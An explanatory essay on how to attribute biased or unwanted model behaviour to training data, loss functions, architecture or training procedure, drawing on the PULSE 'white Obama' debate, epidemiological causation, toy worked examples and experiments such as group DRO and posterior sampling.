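# Attributing unwanted model behavior to data, objectives or architecture

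## What does it mean to say that data, objective or architecture caused a behavior?

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a set of numbers in a program, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished program is called a model. Some models rank job applicants or read X-rays, and others write text. "Unwanted behavior" is any output or pattern of errors that a model's developer or the people affected have reason to reject, such as a face-analysis system misjudging Black women far more often than white men, or a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

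Many AI researchers blame unwanted model behavior on the data, arguing that a model picks up whatever slant its examples contain. Others hold that the training objective or the architecture can also produce such behavior independently of the data. The disagreement became very public in 2020, when PULSE, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs, turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Both sides use the word "cause" freely, so it helps to settle what they mean by it before weighing their evidence.

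### The parts of a model's making

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identify six sources of harm across data collection, development, evaluation and deployment. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, list more than forty, starting with the reading that researchers do before a project begins. Asking what caused a behavior requires a coarser list, which here has five components that a developer can change separately.

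The data are the examples a model learns from. People collect and label them, deciding for instance whether a comment is toxic or a face is smiling, and sometimes another model generates them. Each step can introduce different errors. An app that gathers data through smartphones will miss many older and poorer people, while a dataset that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes may cover everyone and still record the wrong thing.

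The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase or decrease. It is usually a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong a prediction is, which training is meant to reduce. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and each one receives a score, called the reward, which training is meant to increase. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) cites YouTube's recommendation system as having a questionable objective, because its designers optimized it for watch time and clicks when they could have chosen user satisfaction.

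Architecture is the model's structure (its type, depth and width), and size is its number of parameters. Together they limit which patterns the model can represent. The training procedure is how the parameters get from their starting values to their final ones. It includes the size of each adjustment (the learning rate), the order of the examples and when training stops. At or near the end of training, a developer may compress the model so that it needs less memory or computation to run, either by removing some of its parameters (pruning) or by storing them with fewer bits (quantization).

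The boundaries between components are slightly blurry. For example, a penalty on large parameters is mathematically a term added to the loss, but many practitioners would count it as part of the training procedure. The classification matters little as long as experimenters say exactly what they changed.

### Three ways to measure the behavior

A disparity is a difference between groups in some stated measure. If a smile detector misses 20% of women's smiles and 10% of men's, the disparity in its false negative rate is ten percentage points.

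Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% overall, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 41.1%. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

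Bias amplification occurs when a model links a group to a label more strongly than its training data do. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports an example in which men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but the trained model labeled the cook as a man in only 16% of cooking images.

These measures can give different results for the same system. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, produces false positives at different rates for different racial groups, yet *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reports amplification close to zero at almost every risk threshold. Amplification only compares predictions with the training data, so a model that perfectly matches slanted data shows no amplification but can still treat people badly. We can therefore say what caused a bias only after specifying which measure we mean.

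Bias amplification is the excess over what the data contain, but that does not show that the model alone causes it. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that the strength of amplification correlates with the model's capacity, but also with the amount of training data, and that it can vary greatly during training.

### Changing one thing at a time

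Epidemiologists face a similar question because diseases also have many causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease event as an earlier event or condition that was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, given that other conditions are fixed. We can apply this definition to machine learning by changing one component, holding the others fixed, and training again. If the behavior changes, the component was a cause of it in that setting.

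The philosopher Robert Northcott puts the same idea as a subtraction. In Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the strength of a cause C is the effect with C present minus the effect with some baseline C₀ in its place, while the background conditions W stay as constant as possible:

E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W)

This formula requires choosing a baseline and a background. The baseline is what a component is compared with. To measure how much the data mattered, for example, we have to compare them with other data, such as a balanced sample or the same sample with better labels. The background is the rest of the components. Changing either one may change the result.

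*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to whole stages of training, such as pretraining (the long first stage, on general data) or fine-tuning (a later stage on a smaller, chosen dataset). It measures a stage's effect as the actual model's performance minus the performance the model would have had without that stage's updates. Retraining without the stage gives the second number directly but takes a lot of compute, so the paper estimates it from records of the original training run and uses retraining as a check. The estimates correlated with the retraining results at 0.55 to 0.84 on the celebrity photographs, depending on the stage, and at 0.86 to 0.98 on a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity.

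In one of their smaller experiments, which bears directly on the dispute about data, they trained a network on handwritten digits and cut the learning rate tenfold partway through, leaving the other settings alone. The estimated effect of the later training steps shrank. How much a batch of data matters therefore depends partly on the training procedure. Leaving out a training stage tests the combined effect of its data and the settings used to train on that data.

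When the test leaves the behavior unchanged, it is easy to rule out too much. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more images of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague has a model that rarely rates women as suitable for a job, so he also collects more examples of women, but his model's behavior does not change. His labels were human assessors' ratings, used as a proxy for actual qualification, which let the model discriminate by gender. Adding more ratings from the same source did not fix this. He would be wrong to conclude that the data did not cause the behavior, because his experiment ruled out only the number of examples and did not test the labels, which are also part of the data.

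Two faults can also each be enough to cause the same behavior, so that fixing only one makes no difference. If a storm has cut the power and the bulb has also burned out, a new bulb won't bring back the light. Removing a behavior by changing one component is therefore strong evidence that the component was a cause, but if the behavior persists, that is only weak evidence that the component is harmless.

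### A two-group example

A model with one parameter, w, illustrates what the test can and cannot show. The model serves two groups. Group A makes up 90% of the data and has loss w², so it does best at w = 0. Group B makes up the other 10% and has loss (w − 1)², so it does best at w = 1. No example is mislabeled, and the 90/10 split may match the population exactly.

Standard training minimizes the average loss:

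0.9w² + 0.1(w − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 1.8w + 0.2(w − 1), or 2w − 0.2, which is zero at w = 0.1. At that point the loss is 0.01 for group A and 0.81 for group B. The unwanted behavior is this gap of 0.80.

Now make one change at a time, going back to the original set-up before each.

Changing the data to include equal numbers from each group makes the average loss 0.5w² + 0.5(w − 1)². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where each group's loss is 0.25.

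Change the objective. Keep the 90/10 data, but minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worse. Moving w toward one group's optimum hurts the other, so the best that training can do is the point where the losses are equal. That is w = 0.5 again, with a loss of 0.25 for each. (The agreement is no accident, since minimizing the worse group's loss amounts here to minimizing an average with the groups reweighted.)

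Suppose we keep the original data and the average loss but change the architecture, giving the model one parameter per group. Training then sets A's parameter to 0 and B's to 1, and the loss is zero for both groups.

| Change | Loss for A | Loss for B | Gap | Average loss, original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Balanced data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Worst-group objective | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
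| One parameter per group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change closes the whole gap, so by this test the data account for 100% of it, as do the objective and the architecture. It is correct to say that the data caused the gap, as long as this isn't taken to mean that nothing else did.

Stinson describes a similar case in k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters by placing a chosen number of centers to minimize the total distance from points to centers. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and the method places two centers, both land inside the large group. Two centers are enough to give each group its own, but the small group contributes too little to the total distance for the objective to favor placing one there. A simple change to the objective gives each group a center.

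### Why shares of blame do not add up

A behavior can't always be divided into shares such as 60% data, 30% objective and 10% architecture, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. In the two-group example they add up to 300%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the same problem in epidemiology with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. Without the smoking there would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. Without the drinking there would be 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many cases needed both causes and are counted twice. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, make the same point with household lighting, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. The light would fail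 without any one of the five, so each accounts for 100% of it and the system contains "500% causality."

One could make the shares total 100% by applying the three changes to the toy model one after another, crediting each with the part of the gap it removes, and averaging over every possible order. Whichever change comes first removes the whole gap, so each component gets a third. But if a developer thinks of a fourth remedy, such as correcting group B's outputs after training, each gets a quarter, even though the original model is unchanged. The percentages also depend on the measure. If the complaint is about B's loss rather than the gap, balancing the data removes 0.56 of the 0.81, or about 69%, while adding the second parameter removes all of it.

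The biologist Richard Lewontin thought such figures were meaningless wherever causes interact. In his example from *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974), if two men lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one man only makes mortar and the other lays all the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more. Northcott replies that a cause still has a definite strength once the baseline and the background are fixed. The toy model supports both views. Balancing the data reduces the gap by 0.80 if the objective is average loss, and by nothing if the worst-group objective is already in place. Both figures correctly measure the effect of balancing the data under a given objective, but neither is a share of the gap.

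The causes a study can find depend on what it varies. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will call the trait genetic. His neighbor, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, will attribute it to diet. Similarly, a laboratory that trains many architectures on one dataset will tend to attribute differences in behavior to architecture, while a laboratory that trains one architecture on many datasets will attribute them to data.

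### Cause, fix and responsibility

Arguments about biased models often run three questions together: what caused the behavior, what would fix it, and who is responsible for it.

The first two already differ in the table. All three changes close the gap, but balancing the data does so partly by raising A's loss from 0.01 to 0.25. Giving each group its own parameter looks far better, but the model must then be given a person's group to make a prediction. Sagawa and colleagues assume that developers have this information for the training examples but not after training, which is common. Suresh and Guttag observe that even where the information is available, using it may be unlawful in hiring but appropriate in medicine.

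A fix can work without changing the component that best explains the behavior. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot process one amino acid properly. Nearly everyone's diet contains the amino acid, so genes explain who gets ill, and yet, as Wensink and colleagues point out, doctors treat it through diet. Similarly, proof that a model's behavior came from its data would not show that changing the data is the best way to remove the behavior. Zhang and colleagues offer their scores as a diagnostic tool for picking out stages worth inspecting, and leave the choice of remedy to a separate judgment about context and side effects.

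Responsibility is a separate question, although that paper has credit and blame in its title. Its scores measure what a stage of training did to a model, not whether the people who ran the stage acted badly. Stinson also treats the location of a bias and the responsibility for it as separate axes. In one of her examples, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet went without. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. The cause was the ordering rule combined with the shortage of teachers. A sensible fix would have changed the rule or the hiring rather than the data, which were the children's surnames. Whether the officials were negligent depends on whether they should have seen the risk, and Stinson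 thinks the case may fall in a gray area.

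## Is a biased model always the product of biased data?

PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), the program behind the picture of Barack Obama as a white man, turns a small, blurred photograph of a face into a large, sharp one. The blurred photo does not contain enough information to recover the original, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the program looks for any one of them. It uses StyleGAN, an Nvidia model that generates realistic faces from lists of random numbers. PULSE generates a face, shrinks it, compares the result with the blurred input, and adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer. After 100 rounds, it returns an invented face that should match the input when shrunk.

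On June 20, 2020, a Twitter user fed PULSE a pixelated photo of Barack Obama and posted the white face it produced. Other users got white faces from photos of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) tell us* (2020). PULSE's creators wrote that the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though they allowed for other factors.

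### What LeCun and his critics claimed

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was more definite, tweeting the next day that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Nvidia had trained StyleGAN on photos from Flickr, most of them of white people. LeCun wrote that if exactly the same system were trained on photos from Senegal, everyone would look African. In the newsletter *Import AI 202*, Clark (2020) pointed out that the tweet didn't address how datasets come to exist, and that far fewer of them portray people from Senegal.

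Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she had just given. According to VentureBeat, she argued in it that fairness is a matter of society as well as of datasets and math. Her objection therefore covers how people use a system, which no change to the training photos would resolve.

Other critics kept to the technical question. Andrey Kurenkov collected many of their tweets for The Gradient, an online magazine. The computer scientist Charles Isbell wrote that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond any slant in the data. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to prefer one pattern over another when both fit the examples. Maxim Raginsky observed that researchers normally attribute what a model learns to the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss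 function, and he asked why they should drop that explanation when they discuss bias. El Mahdi El Mhamdi blamed the loss function in particular.

LeCun answered on June 22 that he had never said systems were biased *only* when data are biased. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still thought data were now the main cause. Features are the properties of an input that a model bases its predictions on. Seven years earlier, engineers had mostly designed them by hand, and their choices could favor some people over others. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, so he thought this source of bias had largely gone. He also thought that the choice between standard architectures did not favor any type of person. He said PULSE's bias clearly came from the data.

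The disagreement was narrower than the first tweet suggested, since both sides accepted several causes and differed over how much of the bias came from the data. They also disagreed about what counts as data and what counts as algorithm. LeCun preferred to fix the bias by showing the network every category equally often during training, and one critic replied that this is itself an algorithmic choice. The reply was reasonable, because showing rare examples more often has much the same effect as giving them more weight in the loss function.

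### The case for the data

Menon and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. PULSE searches only a restricted region of StyleGAN's possible inputs, because inputs outside it tend not to produce realistic faces. If faces of people of color lay mostly outside that region, the restriction would exclude them. The team moved the region and saw no effect. They also ran the search from many more random starting points, in case it was missing faces it could have found. That made no apparent difference either.

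Another possibility was that PULSE often found no match for people of color and returned a poor match instead. To check, the team sampled 100 photos from each of the seven racial categories in FairFace, a dataset with similar numbers of faces in each category. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino people, with the other groups in between. White people did not have the highest rate, so failed matches could not explain why so many outputs looked white. The newsletter article *Image Resolution in Black and White* misreported these figures as PULSE's accuracy on race after retraining on more diverse data. The team did not retrain any model, and they counted a match as a success whatever race the generated face appeared to be.

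The remaining possible source of the bias was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. A program that searches among StyleGAN's faces will mostly find white ones, which fits LeCun's account well.

The PULSE case does not quite prove that biased data was at fault, because StyleGAN, the image generator PULSE searches, is also the product of an architecture and an objective. Models of its kind sometimes stop generating the rarer sorts of image in their training data, and Menon and colleagues, who developed PULSE, acknowledge that this may have made the dataset's bias worse. The artist Mario Klingemann used a different search of the same StyleGAN model, got more varied faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama, and concluded that PULSE's algorithm was at fault. Clark cautions that Klingemann's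 components were not exactly the same as PULSE's. Menon and colleagues add that a loose enough search of StyleGAN can reproduce even pictures of cats, so finding a face somewhere in the model is weak evidence of what the model normally generates.

### The same data with a different method

A better test would hold the data fixed and change only the method. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using cats and dogs, which are less contentious categories than race.

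They begin with a calculation. Suppose 80% of the original photos show dogs and 20% show cats, and that the photos are so blurred that no blurred image y is more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the original was a dog:

P(dog | y) = 0.8 × P(y | dog) / [0.8 × P(y | dog) + 0.2 × P(y | cat)]

The probability of a dog given y is smallest when y looks as catlike as the assumption allows, with P(y | cat) equal to 2 × P(y | dog). Even then, it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3. A dog is therefore always the better guess, so a method designed to be right as often as possible will produce a dog every time, getting every dog right and every cat wrong. A cat would be the better guess only if P(y | cat) were more than 4 × P(y | dog).

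The data in this example match the population exactly, but a group that makes up a fifth of the population is missing from the output.

PULSE does not calculate these probabilities, so whether it behaves this way had to be tested. Jalal and colleagues trained a later version of StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then tested PULSE on 500 dogs and 125 cats, the same proportions. With photos shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 81% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. When they repeated the experiment with 80% cats and 20% dogs, PULSE turned 98% of the dogs into cats and got only one cat wrong.

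The reversal is just what LeCun had predicted with his example of Senegal. The data decided which group PULSE failed.

How badly the first method failed them is a separate question. Jalal and colleagues ran a second method, posterior sampling, on the same tests. It draws an image at random from all the possible originals, in proportion to their probability given the blurred input, whereas the first method looks for any image that fits. If there is a 2/3 probability that the original is a dog, posterior sampling produces a dog two times out of three. In practice, the program repeatedly adjusts an image toward more probable ones while adding random noise, so that it doesn't always produce the same result.

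A blur so heavy that the input contains no information shows why this balances the errors. If 800 of 1,000 originals are dogs and 200 are cats, the method produces a dog 80% of the time. It turns 160 of the 200 cats into dogs (80%) and 160 of the 800 dogs into cats (20%), so the output still contains 800 dogs and 200 cats. The errors also balance for lighter blurs because, given the blurred input, the original and the output are like two independent draws from the same set of probabilities, so a cat that becomes a dog is exactly as likely as a dog that becomes a cat.

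The measured results at 8 by 8 pixels come fairly close to this.

| Training and test photos | Method | Cats wrong | Dogs wrong | Total wrong, of 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 111 |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) | 129 |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) | 124 |
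| 80% cats, 20% dogs | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) | 165 |

Switching from PULSE to posterior sampling while keeping the same data reduced the share of cats turned into dogs from 81% to 56%. By the test of changing one thing at a time, both PULSE's way of choosing an image and the mix of photos were causes of the disparity. However, posterior sampling made more mistakes overall.

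### Equal numbers of errors are not equal rates

Posterior sampling still fails the minority more often: 56% of cats against 12% of dogs. Whether that counts as fair depends on the definition. One candidate is proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the outputs to equal its share of the originals. Posterior sampling achieves this. Another is representation demographic parity, which requires that members of every group have the same chance of being reconstructed as members of their own group:

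P(output in group i | original in group i) is the same for every i

Posterior sampling cannot give every group the same error rate when one group is a majority and the blur can confuse it with others. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can then achieve both equal error rates and proportional representation. With two groups, such as cats and dogs, proportional representation requires the number of cats reconstructed as dogs to equal the number of dogs reconstructed as cats. The same number of errors is a larger fraction of the smaller group, so that group has a higher error rate.

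A developer who prefers equal rates can get them by sampling as if the two groups were the same size. But the developer must first decide what the groups are, and with race that decision can affect whether the rates are equal. Suppose a method has equal rates for white and Asian people but sometimes reconstructs South Asian faces as East Asian ones. Those reconstructions count as errors only if the developer treats South and East Asians as separate groups. Jalal and colleagues show that, unless the blurred images perfectly distinguish South and East Asians, no method can equalize the rates under both groupings. Posterior sampling avoids the choice because it never uses group labels, but Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness for anyone who thinks historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. Neither definition considers image quality, so a method could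 satisfy one while giving a minority consistently worse pictures.

### Retraining on balanced faces

No one tested anything close to LeCun's prediction about faces until Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) published *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They retrained PULSE and four other methods, once on the FairFace photo set and once on a subset of it in which more than 80% of the faces were white. The subset imitated a widely used collection of celebrity photos. They tested every version on 1,400 faces, 200 from each of seven racial categories, and used an automatic classifier to count how often the reconstruction appeared to belong to a different category from the original. They also computed a disparity score, which is zero when the method does equally well for all seven categories. DDRM, in the table below, builds an image by removing noise in steps.

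| Method | Errors, mostly white training photos | Errors, balanced photos | Disparity score, mostly white | Disparity score, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The DDRM row is the best evidence on this task for the data view. Balanced photos nearly halved DDRM's errors and removed almost all of its disparity. But a developer who had only the mostly white photos could have reached the same score of 0.05 by switching from DDRM to posterior sampling.

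PULSE, the system LeCun was talking about, improved much less. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also gave it tiny images made by averaging many faces, which contained no usable information about race. After training on photos of mostly white people, PULSE turned nearly all of these images into white faces. It produced no white faces after training on racially balanced photos, but almost all the faces were Southeast Asian or Latino, so balancing the data had changed the direction of the bias without removing it.

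The comparison is imperfect. The balanced set had about 87,000 photos and the skewed one about 20,000, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The methods also differ in both their underlying image generators and how they search them, and posterior sampling's pictures are blurrier. Even with balanced photos, none of the five methods passed a statistical test for equal treatment of the seven categories.

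### Hooker's argument for fixing the model

The most direct argument against the data view is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021), an essay by a researcher then at Google Brain. Hooker asks why so many of her colleagues believe that a model merely reflects its dataset. They all accept that architecture, loss function and training settings affect a model's overall accuracy, and choose them accordingly. She sees no reason to think that these choices leave the distribution of errors unchanged. She compares training a model to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

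Her examples include compression, which she and her colleagues found reduces accuracy most for rare groups, and the length of training. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so a developer who stops training early to save time loses more accuracy on those examples than on common ones.

All of these effects depend on some imbalance in the data, which Hooker does not deny. She attributes the high error rates of face-analysis systems on dark-skinned women to the scarcity of these women in the datasets, and describes overall harm as a product of both data and design. Her essay therefore refutes the claim that only data matter, but not LeCun's later claim that data matter most.

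Her argument about remedies is stronger. Resampling or reweighting a dataset works only if developers know in advance which sensitive features are causing the problem and have complete labels for those features and any proxies for them. With millions of images or web pages, they rarely have either. Racial categories are inconsistent across datasets, and people often find it intrusive to be asked about their race. Changing the model can be much less work.

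Posterior sampling supports her case because it needs no group labels, but the worst-group objective of Sagawa and colleagues does not, because it needs a group label for every training example. Whichever fix developers choose, they need at least some labeled examples to check whether it worked.

Hooker also worries that treating bias as a dataset problem lets those who design and train models leave it to somebody else. Isbell had similarly complained to LeCun that blaming the data discourages designers from examining their own assumptions.

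### What the two sides mean by "bias"

Part of the disagreement was over the word "algorithm". Stinson, who starts from the exchange between LeCun and Gebru, finds that people use it in at least three ways. Those who think it absurd to call an algorithm biased have in mind pure mathematics, such as 2 + 2 = 4, which nobody thinks discriminates. Critics and legislators often mean a whole decision system together with the institution that uses it, which can obviously discriminate. Stinson prefers a meaning between these two, a set of rules for a particular task. The same rule can then be harmless in one task and unfair in another. For example, always guessing the majority is harmless when the subjects are cats, but it is a poor way to reconstruct people's faces.

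"Bias" is also ambiguous. In statistics it is a neutral term for a systematic error, such as a sample whose average height is well above the population's. In ethics it means unfair discrimination, which Stinson, following a 1996 paper on computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, takes to include denying people a good on unreasonable grounds. LeCun said he was talking only about societal bias, not inductive bias. But his explanation, that the training photos were mostly of white people, identifies the source of a statistical skew, whereas Gebru was talking about harm. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that it was negligent not to have tested PULSE on people of color, and that criticism applies whether the skew came from the photos or the search.

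Stinson gives the British school-leaving exams of 2020 as an example of unfairness without a sampling error. After the pandemic forced the exams to be cancelled, officials used a model to adjust teachers' grades, based partly on each school's past results. The records covered every school, so the sample was complete. But if no student at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not predict one for anybody there, however good the student. The records did reflect generations of unequal schooling, as a defender of the data view might point out, but even an accurate record of a school's results is a bad reason to lower an individual student's grade.

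The phrase "biased data" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a dataset misrepresents the population, or that some groups in it are smaller than others. The Verge noted that a dataset matching the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white, which would make it biased only in the second sense. In the first sense, biased models do not always come from biased data. Jalal and colleagues tested PULSE on the same mix of cats and dogs it had learned from, and it still failed on 81% of the cats. The data in that test was biased in the second sense, but so is every accurate sample of a population with a minority. The second sense also doesn't explain why PULSE still produced skewed faces after training on FairFace, where the groups were about the same size.

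## How can the loss function decide which groups a model fails?

A model often has to predict something that its input doesn't fully determine, as PULSE did with blurred photos. The training data show how often each answer occurs, but the loss function determines which answer the model learns to give. Changing the loss can therefore change who gets a wrong answer.

### Four losses on the same data

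Suppose an outcome is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the other 20%, and nothing in the input helps tell the cases apart, so the model has to make the same prediction, p, every time.

Squared loss, or L2 loss, is the square of the distance between prediction and outcome. Its average here is

0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p²

The slope is 2p − 1.6, which is zero at p = 0.8. This is the mean of the outcomes.

Absolute loss, or L1 loss, is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Its average is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.8 − 0.6p, which falls until p reaches 1. That value is the median outcome, because the middle value of the sorted outcomes is 1.

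The 0–1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, no matter how close the wrong prediction is. If 80% of the values are 1 and 20% are 0, predicting 1 is wrong 20% of the time and predicting 0 is wrong 80% of the time, so the best prediction is 1, the most common value.

Log loss applies to models that give a probability for every possible outcome. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives outcome 1 a probability of q, the average is

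−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

This is smallest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), at q = 0.8. The model therefore learns the whole 80/20 distribution.

| Loss | Best prediction | Distance from the truth, 80% group | Distance from the truth, 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (L2) | 0.8, the mean | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Absolute (L1) | 1, the median | 0 | 1 |
| 0–1 | 1, the most common value | 0 | 1 |
| Log | 80% for 1, 20% for 0 | depends on how the system uses the probabilities | depends on how the system uses the probabilities |

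Squared loss and log loss both lead to 0.8 here only because the two possible outcomes are 0 and 1. If half the outcomes were 0 and half were 10, a model trained with squared loss would predict 5, which never occurs, while a model trained with log loss would assign each outcome a probability of one half.

None of these formulas has a term for groups, yet under absolute loss and 0–1 loss all of the error falls on the smaller group. In the previous section's example, always guessing "dog" minimizes 0–1 loss.

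### Would L1 loss have shown more Black faces?

El Mahdi El Mhamdi blamed the loss function during the PULSE argument. He predicted in a tweet, which The Gradient reprinted, that if developers trained the system on the whole American population, almost everyone would look white under L2 loss, but more people might look Black under L1 loss.

The 80/20 example suggests the opposite. Let 1 stand for a typical white person's skin tone and 0 for a typical Black person's, and suppose the blurred photo contains no useful information. L2 loss gives 0.8, a slightly darkened white face, while L1 loss gives 1, so every face comes out with a typical white skin tone.

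Real blurred photos do contain some information. If one of them implies a 60% chance that the person is Black, L1 loss gives 0 and L2 loss gives 0.4, so the L1 face is darker. But both predictions cross the midpoint between the two skin tones when the chance passes 50%, so L1 loss makes the faces more extreme without moving any more of them to the Black side.

Skin tone is continuous, so the comparison depends on the shape of the distribution. If most people are near the light end and a minority are spread out toward the dark end, the minority pulls the mean toward darker tones but has less effect on the median, so L2 loss again gives the darker face. Other distributions could reverse this, and El Mhamdi only said "might". His example was probably wrong, but he was right that bias also comes from algorithmic choices.

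### From a probability to a single guess

A model that has learned the right probabilities can still exaggerate a pattern in its data if it has to give a single answer. This could explain why men made up 33% of the cooks in Zhao and colleagues' training images but only 16% in the model's predictions. If the pictures gave no clue to the cook's gender, a model that always picks the more likely label would call every cook a woman. If they made gender obvious, the share of men would stay at 33%. If some pictures are clear and others are not, the share should fall somewhere in between.

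The model scores every combination of an activity and the people and objects involved in it, then outputs the highest-scoring one. Across 212 activities, the link between activity and gender was on average 5 percentage points stronger in the predictions than in the training data. The increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had a share of at least 70%. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training images but 12% in the predictions, while their share of the people tuning rose from 88% to 100%.

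Zhao and colleagues then changed how the program picks its answers, without retraining the model. They required the share of men in each activity, across the whole test set, to stay within five points of the share in the training data. The program labels every image, checks the totals, lowers the scores of whichever gender is over the limit for an activity, and labels the images again, up to 100 times. Average amplification on the test set fell from 4.2 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%. The share of men among the cooks rose only to 20%.

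The amplification therefore depends partly on how a program turns scores into answers, which is a property of neither the data nor the trained parameters. The experiment does not show that picking the top score originally caused the amplification, because forcing the ratios would also hide errors in the scores.

If the single best guess is responsible, amplification should grow as the inputs become less informative. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, tested something close to this with 5,000 invented university applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. They divided the number of admissions a model predicted for that group by the number in the data, so a ratio below 1 means the model underestimates the group's admissions. Adding random noise to the applicants' numerical scores made the underestimation worse. The noise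 did not change the recorded admissions, so the models' predictions were misrepresenting the data.

The underestimation also got worse with stronger regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely, for example by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early.

### Training for the worst-off group

All of the losses above are averaged over the whole dataset. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is the worst-group objective of the two-group example, extended to any number of groups:

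minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for the average loss on the training examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weight of a group with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the parameters in proportion to the current group's weight.

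They tested it on three datasets, each with a cue that is usually but not always reliable. In the celebrity photos, the cue for hair color is gender. For Waterbirds, they pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negations such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first in only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

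| Worst-group accuracy on new examples | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity photos, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Celebrity photos, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity photos, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
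| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

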